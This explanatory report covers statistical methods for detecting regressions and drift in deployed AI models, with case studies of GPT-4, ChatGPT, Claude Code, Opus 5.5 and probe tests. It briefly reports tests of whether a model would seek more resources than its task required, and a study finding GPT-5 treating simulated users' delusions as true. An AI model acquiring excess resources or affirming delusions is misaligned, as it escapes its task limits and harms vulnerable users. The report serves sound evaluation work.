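The formulas rest on assumptions, which an A/A test checks directly. The tester runs the same system twice and applies the alarm rule to the two results. Any alarm is false because the system hasn't changed. Over many such pairs, a rule with a 5% false alarm rate should raise an alarm for about one pair in 20.

On September 30, 2026, Naufel Arnob, an engineer at the software company Verne, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same 150 math problems ten times at temperature 0.7, through the same provider (Arnob, 2026, *LLM regression testing*). Its scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 10 differed by 3 points or more, so a team that treated a 3-point gap as a regression would have raised a false alarm in 22% of comparisons. A paired test on the individual problems raised no false alarms. The pairs overlap, so they are not 45 independent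 trials, but the contrast between the two methods is still clear.

With one run of the 150 problems, the smallest drop that Arnob's paired test could reliably detect was 8.15 points; it would have been about 12 points without pairing. Running each problem five times reduced the paired test's minimum to 3.6 points. At temperature 0, the scores varied by only 0.67 points, which is the effect of the model's answer changing on one problem.

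Agent tests can be noisier. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), 23 runs of one unchanged setup on the same 95 tool-use tasks scored between 57.9% and 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the tasks were independent, the formula would give a standard deviation of at most about 4.7 points. Chance could explain the excess, but the scoring probably contributed, because an AI model wrote a new list of key points for each task on every run.

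Kaplan's version covered 40 combinations of model, training and settings, each sampled twice. On questions about whether a model would seek more resources than its task required, the test found a difference in 2 of the 40 pairs, matching the expected false alarm rate of 5%. A small team can't check its error rate as precisely. If it runs ten pairs and sees no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

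A test that can never detect a drop would also pass an A/A test, so the team needs a positive control, a deliberate degradation that the test should catch. The team could shorten the agent's thinking time or withhold some of the purchase orders. Kaplan trained a model on 6,000 harmful medical answers and confirmed that the test detected the damage, a 12-point drop on the resource questions.

If a working alarm doesn't go off, that still doesn't prove that nothing changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), the paper from which Kaplan adapted the method, states in advance the smallest loss that matters. It calls two versions equivalent only if every value in the 90% interval for their difference is smaller than that loss. Suppose the invoice score has a standard deviation of 5 points from Monday to Monday. One normal result is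 then consistent with a drop of up to about 8 points, so the team can't yet rule out a 5-point regression.

### Why daily checks produce false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If the team tests fresh results at that rate every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. With weekly tests, the chance is 93% over a year.

Retesting all the accumulated results each day doesn't solve this. The false-positive rate grows more slowly because successive tests share data, but every test is another chance to catch the score at an unlucky moment. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, describe repeated testing as a "particularly pernicious" way to produce false positives. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, found that developers at Netflix did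 it anyway because they wanted to catch faulty releases early. Repeated testing also distorts comparisons of detection speed. When Li applied it to a judge model that changed partway through, 16 of 60 runs gave an alarm before the change.

The team could demand much stronger evidence at each Monday check, but methods that accumulate evidence from week to week are better. If the team judged each Monday separately, it would ignore a run of slightly bad weeks.

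### The cumulative sum chart

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up shortfalls from the baseline. Each week the team computes

*z* = (baseline score − this week's score) / standard deviation

and updates a running sum:

*S*(new) = max(0, *S*(old) + *z* − *k*).

The allowance *k* absorbs small shortfalls, so that those due to chance don't build up in the sum *S*. The statistics program JMP sets *k* by default to half the shift the user wants to detect. If *S* would fall below zero, it is reset to zero, so a good month can't hide a later decline. An alarm is raised when *S* exceeds a limit, *h*.

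Suppose the invoice agent averages 32 correct out of 40 in the baseline period, with a standard deviation of two cases, or 5 percentage points. The team wants to detect a drop of one standard deviation, so it sets *k* to 0.5. It sets *h* to 4. In this invented series, the agent gets worse just before week 5.

| Week | Correct | *z* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 31 | 0.5 | 0 |
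| 3 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 33 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 29 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 30 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 29 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 31 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 29 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 29 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The alarm sounds in week 10, the sixth Monday after the change. No single week's score was low enough to fail an ordinary 5% test, which would have required 28 or lower. The chart also roughly dates the change: the sum last rose from zero in week 5, so the team should look at what the provider or its own staff changed around then.

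According to tables from the software company SAS, a chart with these settings raises a false alarm once in 335 checks on average. That is more than six years of weekly checks on Mondays, but only 11 months of daily ones.

The figure assumes that weekly scores are independent, follow a bell curve and have an exactly known baseline. The last assumption matters a lot. The average of eight baseline Mondays has a standard error of 0.35 standard deviations. If the team sets the baseline too high by a quarter of a standard deviation, unchanged performance looks like a small permanent decline, and the average time between false alarms falls from 335 weeks to 77. An error of half a standard deviation reduces it to 27 weeks. A team with a short baseline should therefore treat its first alarm with some suspicion and keep collecting baseline runs while it still has good reason to think the agent is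 unchanged.

### Tests that stay valid at every look

CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm if the team runs it long enough. An always-valid test limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often anyone checks the results. One example is the betting method that Li applied to the judge, which the team can also use to monitor the agent.

The team again starts with one dollar, this time betting that the agent has become worse. After each case it multiplies its money by

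1 + *λ*(*p*₀ − *x*),

where *p*₀ is the baseline pass rate, *x* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and *λ* sets the size of the bet. With *p*₀ = 0.8 and *λ* = 0.25, a pass multiplies the money by 0.95 and a failure by 1.20. If the agent still passes 80% of the time, the average factor is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 1.20 = 1, so the bet is fair. Differences in difficulty between cases can only lower the expected total after a full Monday's run. The one-in-20 limit on ever reaching 20 dollars follows from a result called Ville's inequality.

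On the series above, the dollar shrinks to 61 cents by week 4 and grows to $6.75 by week 10, when the CUSUM chart has already raised an alarm. If the next three Mondays had 29, 30 and 29 correct, the total would pass $20 in week 13. The three-week wait comes with a stricter guarantee against false alarms, since the CUSUM chart has roughly a one-in-seven chance of one in any year.

In a typical healthy week the bettor keeps only 83% of the money, so after a healthy year almost nothing is left to bet with and a real decline would take months to show. The team could start a new dollar every quarter and raise the limit to 80 dollars, which keeps the chance of a false alarm in any one year at or below 5%. Li reduces the losses by basing each bet on earlier results, so the bets stay small until those results suggest a decline.

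Betting isn't always slower. Li compared it with a relative of CUSUM whose limit kept false alarms to 10% over the whole test. On one dataset, betting detected a subtle update to the judge in nearly all runs, while the CUSUM relative detected it in only 8%. On another dataset, the rates were 83% for betting and 40% for the CUSUM relative. Such comparisons depend largely on how strictly each method limits false alarms and how well it is tuned.

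Lindon and colleagues' sequential test compares whole distributions instead of averages. This matters at Netflix because a release can leave the average time between pressing play and the start of a video unchanged while the longest waits get worse. The accounting team might see the same pattern in process signals, for instance if the average number of tokens held steady while a few runs stopped early. Netflix runs the old and new software side by side, but a customer who has lost access to the old model can only compare the new one with stored results.

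### Watching many tasks and signals

If the team tests each of its 40 cases separately at a 5% error rate, it should expect two false alarms every Monday. Individual results are much less stable than totals. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that when an unchanged AI judge marked the same answers twice, the overall score moved by about a point but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed.

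The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 40 tests, each one gets 0.125%. The minimum detectable effect rises from 2.8 standard errors to about 4.1, so the team needs roughly twice as many runs to find the same drop. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims that one model beats another are reliable only if the analysis pairs results by question and corrects for multiple tests.

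Testing only the total can miss a decline confined to one topic. In Li's simulations, a single overall monitor never detected a mild decline of this kind at any of the three sampling rates tried, whereas separate monitors for each topic did. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine results from several groups of tasks into one decision. Pooling all the flips works best when the damage is widespread. When only one group suffers, the best method is to take the largest standardized drop and calculate how often chance would produce a drop that large in any group. Fisher's method, which combines the separate probabilities, performs somewhere between the other two.

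A reasonable plan for the invoices is five charts: one for the total and one each for scans, part payments, duplicates and plain matches. If each chart gives a false alarm every 335 weeks, the team can expect one from the set about every 67 weeks, or somewhat less often because the charts overlap. Raising *h* to 5 lengthens the interval for the set to 186 weeks. The team can leave process signals out of this calculation if a shift in one only leads them to rerun some cases.

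The number of false alarms grows with the number of users. If a thousand teams each run one such chart, about three will get a false alarm in any given week. An isolated report that a model has declined is therefore weak evidence to anyone who doesn't know how many other teams were monitoring it.

### How long one user has to wait

A higher limit on the CUSUM chart means fewer false alarms and a longer wait. With *k* at 0.5 and a weekly standard deviation of 5 points, the SAS tables give these averages:

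| Mondays until an alarm | *h* = 3 | *h* = 4 | *h* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 118 | 335 | 931 |
| 2.5-point drop | 17 | 27 | 38 |
| 5-point drop | 6.4 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 10-point drop | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Raising *h* from 3 to 5 is a good trade because it makes false alarms eight times rarer and adds four weeks to the time needed to detect a 5-point drop. A smaller *k* suits smaller drops. With *k* at 0.25 and *h* at 8, the chart takes 29 Mondays to detect a 2.5-point drop, about as long as in the middle column, but it gives a false alarm once in 737 Mondays instead of once in 335.

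A change falls, on average, halfway between two checks, so

detection delay ≈ (checks until an alarm − ½) × time between checks.

At *h* = 4, a weekly test takes about 20 days to detect a 10-point drop and 55 days to detect a 5-point one. OpenAI's accidental cut to Extended thinking lasted 25 days. If it had lowered the invoice agent's performance by 10 points, an alarm would typically have come just before the repair. A 5-point drop would usually not have triggered one until afterwards. OpenAI's "chat-latest" alias moved to a new model after 62 days, so a 5-point regression in the old model could have gone unnoticed for most of that time.

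With monthly checks, the same delays grow to nearly three months and nearly eight months. At that pace, one user gets an early warning only of failures so severe that the accountant would notice them anyway.

Frozen cases can speed up detection because they don't have to follow the schedule of the live work. A team that closes its books monthly can run old closings every day and detect a 5-point drop in about eight days, though it should raise *h* to keep false alarms rare. It can also run each case four times on the same Monday. If all the noise comes from the agent's randomness, this halves the standard deviation, and a 5-point drop takes 3.3 Mondays to detect instead of 8.4. Differences between servers, like those Kaplan observed, limit how much the repeated runs help.

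Live work can't be sped up in this way. Suppose a user gives an agent one job a month, and its success rate falls from the usual 90% to 70%. Raising an alarm at five or more failures in 20 jobs would carry a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 76% chance of catching the decline, but the 20 jobs would take 20 months. Twenty users with similar jobs would produce 20 results in one month, which would serve the same purpose if the same change affected them all and somebody could combine the results.

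## What repeated tests of deployed models have found

Large drops in performance are the easiest to prove. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the study that first drew wide attention to regressions in deployed models, reported several. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that ran ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI still offered both versions to programmers, so Chen and colleagues could put the same questions to each.

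| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | Change in GPT-3.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% | +26.6 |
| Count the "happy numbers" in a range | 83.6% | 35.2% | +17.6 |
| Write code that passes its tests as returned | 52.0% | 10.0% | −20.0 |
| Answer medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% | −0.8 |
| Research a question as an agent | 1.2% | 37.8% | about −9 |
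| Give an opinion in a survey | 97.6% | 22.1% | +2 |
| Answer questions it should refuse | 21.0% | 5.0% | +6.0 |

The performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often changed in opposite directions, so the results did not justify headlines asking whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes James Zou, one of the researchers, as saying it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether either model was improving or declining.

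On the opinion survey, at least, the changes between versions went well beyond chance. When Chen and colleagues gave the survey twice to the same version of GPT-3.5, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions. Kaplan calls the repeated survey the closest published counterpart to a test with nothing changed, but adds that neither this study nor the later drift studies in the same review stated how small a change they could detect.

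That omission matters most for the medical exam, where the drop was small. In June, GPT-4 gave different answers to 12.2% of the questions, but its accuracy fell by only 4.2 points. If every changed answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, about 8% of the questions got worse and 4% got better. A hospital that kept 100 such questions would have seen roughly eight new errors and four corrections. If errors and corrections were equally likely, a split at least that skewed toward errors would occur 19% of the time, so the hospital could not have concluded that the model had regressed.

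Some of the largest changes were in the format of the answers. In June, GPT-4 began to put its code between marks that tell a chat window to display it as code. The grading site rejected programs that included these marks. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4 had become better at these problems, but a company that fed its replies straight into other software would have seen most of them fail.

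Much of the agent's improvement from 1.2% to 37.8% also came from formatting. The March version sometimes found the right answer but did not format it as the harness required, so the harness returned an error. In both cases, a user could have fixed the problem with a small change to the harness. A test of the whole workflow would have caught the failure, but only someone who read the outputs would have known how easy the fix was.

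### The prime-number result

The most widely repeated figures came from the first version of the paper, in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. In the revised version, it fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The figures differ because Chen and colleagues tested the same models on a different set of questions. They first asked about 500 numbers, all of them prime, and later added 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves.

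In June, GPT-4 called nearly every number composite. Answering this way scores close to zero on a list of primes and about 50% on a list that is half primes, although the model is equally bad at the task in both cases. The old accuracy figure can be calculated from the revised test, in which 50% of the numbers were prime and GPT-4 wrongly called 48.8% of the whole set composite. The primes it identified correctly therefore made up 1.2% of the set, which is 2.4% of all the primes (1.2 / 50).

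The March version did better than guessing. If it still recognized 97.6% of the primes, they contributed 48.8 points of its 84.0% score. The other 35.2 points must have come from the composites, so it got about 70% of those right.

The prompt asked the model to reason step by step, which raised GPT-4's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March. In June the instruction made no difference, because the model mostly ignored it and answered at once. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Anyone tracking reply length would have noticed the change after a handful of questions, long before they could have measured accuracy.

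Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected in 2023 that the study had shown a change in behavior, which many readers mistook for a loss of ability. A model that no longer writes out its reasoning in response to one prompt may still do so in response to another. This is a strong objection to the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable, but it matters less to a user whose prompt worked in March and failed in June, since that user's results got worse even if different instructions would have worked. The distinction mainly affects the remedy, because the user should try rewriting the prompt before looking for another provider.

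The dispute also shows how a badly balanced set of cases can mislead. Suppose all 40 of the accounting team's invoice cases contained a mismatch. If an update made the agent flag every invoice, its score would rise to 100%, but the accountants would have to check correct invoices every Monday. The team needs enough invoices without mismatches in the set to expose an agent that always gives the same answer.

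### One model name, two months apart

Chen and colleagues compared versions that OpenAI had labeled, whereas *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found a reversal under a single name, "gpt-5-chat-latest". The researchers tested whether ChatGPT encourages delusions by having another AI model, Kimi K2, play a trusting user who was drawn to conspiracy theories or showed early signs of mania. Kimi K2 held 14 conversations of 20 turns each, and a fixed version of GPT-5 graded every reply for harmful behavior, such as treating a delusion as true, and helpful behavior, such as pushing back.

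In mid-August 2025, the grader found roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. In early October, the ratio was roughly reversed. Two research assistants who read the October conversations also found more helpful than harmful behavior, but only by about 2.6 to 1.

The comparison is fairly convincing because ChatGPT-4o, tested on the same two occasions, scored about the same both times. If the simulated user or the grader had caused the reversal, ChatGPT-4o's scores should have changed too. A weakness is that the inputs were not kept identical between tests. Kimi K2 wrote each message in response to the last reply, so a small early difference could change the rest of the conversation. That adds noise, and 14 conversations is a small sample, but it is hard to see how noise could reverse a tenfold difference in one model while leaving the other's scores about the same.

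The name was an alias, and OpenAI's documentation stated that it pointed to whichever version ChatGPT was using, so customers should have expected changes. Kirgis and colleagues ran only two tests, so they could not tell whether the change came in August or the day before the second test. Most people would also call the change an improvement, so it was behavioral drift rather than a regression.

The October tests also support testing through the route that people use. On a scale that adds up the number and strength of harmful behaviors in each reply, ChatGPT-4o scored 12.7 through the endpoint and 7.4 through the chat window. ChatGPT-5 scored 1.95 through the endpoint and 2.26 through the chat window. Because the gap changed direction between models, a customer could not have used the same correction for both models to predict one route's score from the other's.

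### Chatbots asked the same questions for weeks

More frequent tests can show when a change happened, but only if they start before it. In arguing for daily or weekly monitoring, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, notes that researchers generally cannot find out afterward what a chatbot would have told people a month earlier.

Much of the regular testing has been about politics. *Changing Tunes* (Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) put 200 questions on 12 political topics to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral, with a small shift to the right and more hedging over time. The shifts often coincided with new releases, so the study partly measured differences between successive models. Users who always take the newest model still experience those differences. More hedging might suit someone reading political answers but annoy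 a lawyer who asked for a firm view of a lease.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested more often and kept to the same model names where possible. From September 13 to October 12, 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations twice a day to score 40 actions by US presidents and 15 possible reforms. The second run repeated the same prompt immediately after the first, which gave a daily measure of chance variation.

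Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, on a scale from −5 to +5 for the presidential actions. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the items each day. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points for four of the five configurations. Shuffling the items thus seems to have changed the answers at least as much as those 24 days did. A team that sends its agent 40 invoices in one batch should therefore also keep them in the same order each time, or it will add noise.

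Against this background, Vasilyev found three changes in the services themselves:

- Mistral's chatbot changed on September 27 and stayed changed. Its comments on the presidential actions grew from 31 characters to 90, its confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale, and its scores became milder. Mistral was moving accounts to a new version of its product at the time, but all that a user saw at first was that "incognito" chats had become "temporary" ones.
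- Claude Sonnet 5 behaved differently on six days between September 18 and 24. Its comments were about 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested. On those days it also gave August 2026 as the end of its training data, instead of its usual January.
- Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral scores on five days between September 15 and 21. At one of its two effort settings, the share of zero scores rose from 2.5% to 14%. The length of its comments and its stated training date did not change.

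The Mistral evidence is the strongest, since every day after the switch had longer comments and lower confidence than every day before it. For Sonnet, Vasilyev could separate the days by the reported training date, without relying on the scores. Vasilyev picked out the unusual Opus days by looking at the results, which makes chance patterns easier to find. But 11 of 12 measures still differed at the 5% level between all the days before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22 and all the days after. Results at both effort settings also shifted together, which suggests a common cause on Anthropic's side, though Vasilyev does not know what it was.

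Nobody can say whether these changes made the chatbots worse, because there is no agreed score for a presidency. But they show that a service can change for a few days and return to normal with almost no sign to its users. A weekly test is poorly suited to detecting such brief changes. September 21 was the only Monday among the unusual days for either Claude model. A week later, Opus 5 was back to normal, while Sonnet 5 gave both training dates at different times of the day, so Vasilyev left that day out of the comparison. After a single bad Monday, the accounting team's cumulative chart would have raised an alarm only if the score had been at least four and a half standard deviations below the baseline.

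Steps of this kind may be common. According to Vasilyev's review of earlier work, Cen and colleagues (2025) queried twelve models almost daily in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* and also found abrupt steps, along with gradual drift. Some steps matched known updates, while others had no known explanation.

### The January 2026 alert on Claude Code

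Since at least January 2026, a site called MarginLab has run Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line program, on 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems. The benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. MarginLab adds no extra layer around Claude Code, so a fault in Anthropic's harness can lower the score, as it would lower the quality of a programmer's work.

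At the end of January, MarginLab reported a statistically significant fall in Claude Code's pass rate, from a baseline of 58% to 54% of 655 runs over the previous 30 days. The result reached a large audience through *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, a post by qwesr123 on the forum Hacker News. A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team replied there that the company had introduced a fault in the harness on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28.

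The tracker raised an alarm and the provider confirmed a fault, but that fault may not explain the alarm. It lasted two days, so it would have had to be very severe to explain a fall averaged over 30 days.

If the runs were spread evenly over the month, two days would account for one fifteenth of them. Claude Code normally passed 58% of its tasks, so failing every task on both days would have lowered the monthly rate by only 58 / 15, or 3.9 points. The fault could therefore have caused the whole decline only if it had made every task fail on those days.

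The runs may not have been spread evenly, since 655 is only about 13 days' worth at 50 a day. If 100 of them fell on the two bad days, those days made up a larger share of the total than an even spread would give. A 4-point fall over 655 runs means 26 fewer passes than usual. If all 26 were lost in those 100 runs, Claude Code would have passed 32 of them instead of 58. A drop to 32% would be visible on a daily chart, since an unchanged agent with a 58% pass rate scores between 44% and 72% on most days. If the fault affected three daily batches, because it began on one date and ended two dates later, the pass rate on those days would still have fallen to about 41%.

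Chance is a more likely explanation for much of the fall. With 655 runs, the standard error is 1.9 points, so a drop of 4 points is 2.1 standard errors, which is just significant at the usual 5% level. This assumes that MarginLab knew the baseline exactly. If the baseline came from a similar number of runs, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points and the fall would not be significant. The site also updated its results every day, and each update was another opportunity for a chance fall to appear significant.

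The fault and ordinary variation quite plausibly both contributed to the drop. If the fault lowered the rate by 10 points on 100 runs, it lowered the monthly rate by 1.5 points, and ordinary variation could easily account for the other 2.5. The alert and the fault were both real, but the alert is weak evidence that the tracker detected the fault.

A co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark that inspired SWE-Bench Pro, objected to the sample size. The co-author would have used 300 tasks and run them five or ten times a day, because scores from a single run of 50 tasks vary a great deal for reasons such as overloaded servers. This criticism of the daily scores is fair, but it applies less to the alert, which pooled 655 runs. MarginLab's operator estimated that the existing 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day at Anthropic's usage prices, and avoided most of that cost by using a $200 monthly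 subscription. The co-author's plan required 30 to 60 times as many runs, which would cost roughly $3,000 to $9,000 a day at the same usage prices.

Other programmers disagreed with the co-author. They argued that if Claude Code writes worse code when Anthropic's servers are busy, a tracker should record that, because customers receive the worse code. They were right about the purpose of the test, but MarginLab would have had to test at several times of day to distinguish this problem from a lasting decline.

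The tracker later displayed how much its score had to change before it reported a difference. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the thresholds as 13.8 points for one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 points for 350 tasks and 2.3 points for 1,400. These are alarm thresholds, so the minimum detectable effects are larger. The tracker also began to report process signals such as tool calls and running time. These signals could have helped in January, because a harness fault may change how an agent works on many tasks that it still passes.

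### LiveNerf's 30 days with Opus 5.5

LiveNerf, an open-source project, tested the common complaint that companies quietly weaken their models after launch. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) reports the results, which are unusually informative because the project stated its threshold in advance, measured how small a change it could detect, and published its failures.

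NinjaHawk began on September 24, 2026, about two and a half days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The project screened 2,336 questions from science, mathematics and general knowledge tests by asking each one four times. Opus 5.5 was either right every time or wrong every time on about 97% of them. The project drew a fixed panel of 78 questions from the rest, which the model had answered correctly only some of the time. LiveNerf then ran the panel every day through a pinned version of Claude Code, along with 12 control questions.

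The first ten days served as the baseline, so the baseline answers were separate from the ones NinjaHawk had used to choose the questions. This avoids selection bias in the baseline.

| Period | Accuracy | Change from baseline (points) | Median tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 58.4% | | 588 |
| Days 11–20 | 59.2% | +0.7 ± 1.8 | 606 |
| Days 21–30 | 57.1% | −1.5 ± 1.8 | 594 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors. Neither change was close to statistically significant. The result for days 21 to 30 is compatible with a true drop of about 5 points, so it does not show that Opus 5.5 stayed the same. By October 27, NinjaHawk had collected 34 days of results and extended the project to 45 days, and a third comparison period was in progress.

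#### Why the standard error is so small

If LiveNerf asked each question once a day, each ten-day period contained 780 answers. If those answers were independent and each had a 58.4% chance of being correct, the standard error for one period would be √(0.584 × 0.416 / 780), or 1.8 points. The standard error of the difference between two periods would be √2 times as large, or 2.5 points, whereas NinjaHawk reports 1.8.

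Pairing accounts for the gap. The simple formula treats every question as if Opus 5.5 had a 58.4% chance of answering it correctly. In reality it may get one question right nine days in ten and another only twice. If the average pass rate is *p* and question *i* has its own pass rate *pᵢ*, the variance of an answer splits into two parts:

*p*(1 − *p*) = average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) + variance of the *pᵢ*.

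The average on the right is the day-to-day randomness of the answers, and the variance of the *pᵢ* measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. Pairing cancels this variance. In the extreme case where Opus 5.5 always passed one half of the panel and always failed the other, the simple formula would predict a lot of noise, but the score would be exactly 50% every day.

Without pairing, LiveNerf would have needed nearly twice as many answers for the same precision, based on its reported standard error. The total variance is 0.584 × 0.416 = 0.243. With pairing, only the randomness, *v*, contributes to the error of the difference, so 2*v* / 780 = 0.018², which gives *v* = 0.126. Lasting differences between questions therefore made up about half the variance, even though NinjaHawk had chosen questions that seemed uncertain.

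LiveNerf still could not reliably detect drops smaller than 6.6 points. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a standard error of 1.8 would have made drops of about 5 points reliably detectable. NinjaHawk required 99% confidence before declaring a change, which reduces false alarms but makes small drops harder to detect.

#### What happened when the model really changed

NinjaHawk ran positive controls to check that the panel could detect a known change. These controls lowered the effort setting, which governs how long Opus 5.5 reasons. Another check replaced Opus 5.5 with its predecessor, Opus 5.

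| Deliberate change | Accuracy (points) | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| High effort to medium | −4.2 ± 3.9 | −26% |
| High effort to low | −8.3 ± 4.5 | −62% |
| Opus 5.5 to Opus 5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 | −23% |

Accuracy fell in all three checks, but always by less than two standard errors, so the panel failed every check when judged by accuracy alone. A ten-day period includes more answers than the checks did, and its smaller standard error of 1.8 points would have made the cut to low effort obvious. The drop from the cut to medium would have been 2.3 standard errors, still short of the 99% threshold. So even with ten days of data, LiveNerf would more likely than not miss a change like OpenAI's shortening of ChatGPT's thinking times if accuracy fell by only 4 points.

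Lowering the effort setting changed token counts far more clearly than accuracy scores. Even the cut to medium effort reduced token use by 26%, while the median token count stayed within about 3% of its starting value during the 30 days of the real test. This is decent evidence that Anthropic did not lower the effort setting for these questions, and it is stronger evidence than the accuracy scores provide. It does not rule out a change that made the answers worse without making them shorter.

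Token counts are also a poor guide to what caused a change. Switching to Opus 5 cut them by 23%, nearly the same as switching to medium effort, so someone who saw such a fall could be confident that something had changed but could not tell whether it was the model or the effort setting.

#### Faulty answer keys

When NinjaHawk reviewed 80 questions, including two that the project later excluded, eight appeared to have wrong answers in the key and about 30 were ambiguous. Ordinary benchmarks have faulty questions too, but LiveNerf's selection method tended to select them. A strong model usually answers a clear question correctly every time. If its answers vary, the question may be hard, or the key may be wrong and the model's answers may match the key only some of the time.

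A wrong answer key can hide a decline, because a model that gives the true answer less often may match the key more often. If Opus 5.5 scored 10 points lower on 70 sound questions and 10 points higher on eight with wrong keys, the panel would show a drop of 7.9 points, and the faulty questions would hide a fifth of the decline. Ambiguous questions distort results less systematically, but a harmless change in how the model reads them can look like a change in ability.

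NinjaHawk left the panel unchanged and calculated separately how much the faulty questions mattered. That was the right choice once the test had begun, because removing questions after seeing the results would have raised suspicion that the project was choosing its conclusion. The accounting team can do better by checking the answers before it freezes its cases. It should check most carefully the invoices on which the agent's answers seem inconsistent, since these are the most informative cases and the most likely to contain a mistake by the accountants.

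### Exam questions and professional work

LiveNerf's evidence comes from exam-style questions, which have short answers and don't require consulting documents or other people. Most of the results from Chen and colleagues also come from such questions. Their medical test used questions from the US licensing exam, so it measured professional knowledge, but GPT-4 did not have to read a patient's records or notice that a test result was missing. Their 50 coding problems came from a site where programmers practice, and all were rated easy.

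The political studies tested models on opinions and judgments that have no agreed answer. Kirgis and colleagues ran tests closer to how people use chatbots in private life, though with a simulated person. Their results and Vasilyev's are good evidence that services change without warning, but an accountant or a lawyer could not infer from them that the services' work had become worse.

MarginLab's tracker comes closest to professional work, because its tasks require an agent to change software over many steps using the same product that programmers use. But automatic tests still decide whether the agent has succeeded. In METR's study, project maintainers rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed such tests. Scores from the automatic grader also rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate. METR considers this trend less certain than the gap itself,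 but the trend is more worrying for anyone who relies on a tracker, because it suggests that the score can change without a matching change in the quality of the work.

None of these tests followed an organization's recurring job, with its own documents and standard for acceptable work. In early 2026, a programmer who wanted that kind of evidence had to look in the logs of past Claude Code sessions.

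## Cheap probes that detect any change in a model's outputs

Running real tasks often enough to catch a short-lived decline is expensive, and even MarginLab's 50 coding tasks a day could reveal only large drops. A much cheaper test uses a probe, a short fixed prompt such as a request for a random number or just the letter "x". A program sends the probe many times and checks whether the mix of replies has changed since the previous week. Most probes have no right answer, so the replies don't need grading. But a change in the replies doesn't show whether the model has become worse.

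### Comparing replies instead of scores

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a formal test. They asked a model to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text, sampling about ten replies of up to 50 tokens for each. To compare two replies, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. They then combined these counts into a distance:

distance = (average match between two old replies) + (average match between two new replies) − 2 × (average match between an old reply and a new one).

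If nothing has changed, old and new replies resemble each other as closely as replies within each set do, and the distance between the sets is close to zero. In the summer of 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models because their replies differed from those of Meta's published weights.

One of their experiments helps explain why a trivial prompt can reveal a change in an unrelated skill. They trained a small Llama model further on computer code, and after only 42 training steps, the test detected a change in its continuations of Wikipedia text more than half the time. Further training usually alters all of a model's weights, so it tends to change the model's outputs at least slightly on all kinds of prompts.

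### The probabilities behind a single token

The token a model writes reveals little of what the model computed. If the probability of one token falls from 50% to 45%, someone who sees only the chosen tokens needs about 1,560 replies from before the change and as many from after it to detect the difference reliably, by the same formula as for pass rates. Some endpoints also return the log probability of each likely token, the natural logarithm of its probability. In this example, every reply includes the token's log probability, which falls from −0.69 to −0.80.

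Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on these numbers. Their program sends the letter "x", asks for one token, and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. The values fluctuate from request to request, partly because of the batch effects that Thinking Machines described, so the program averages several readings. The test statistic is

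*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |average log probability before − average log probability after|,

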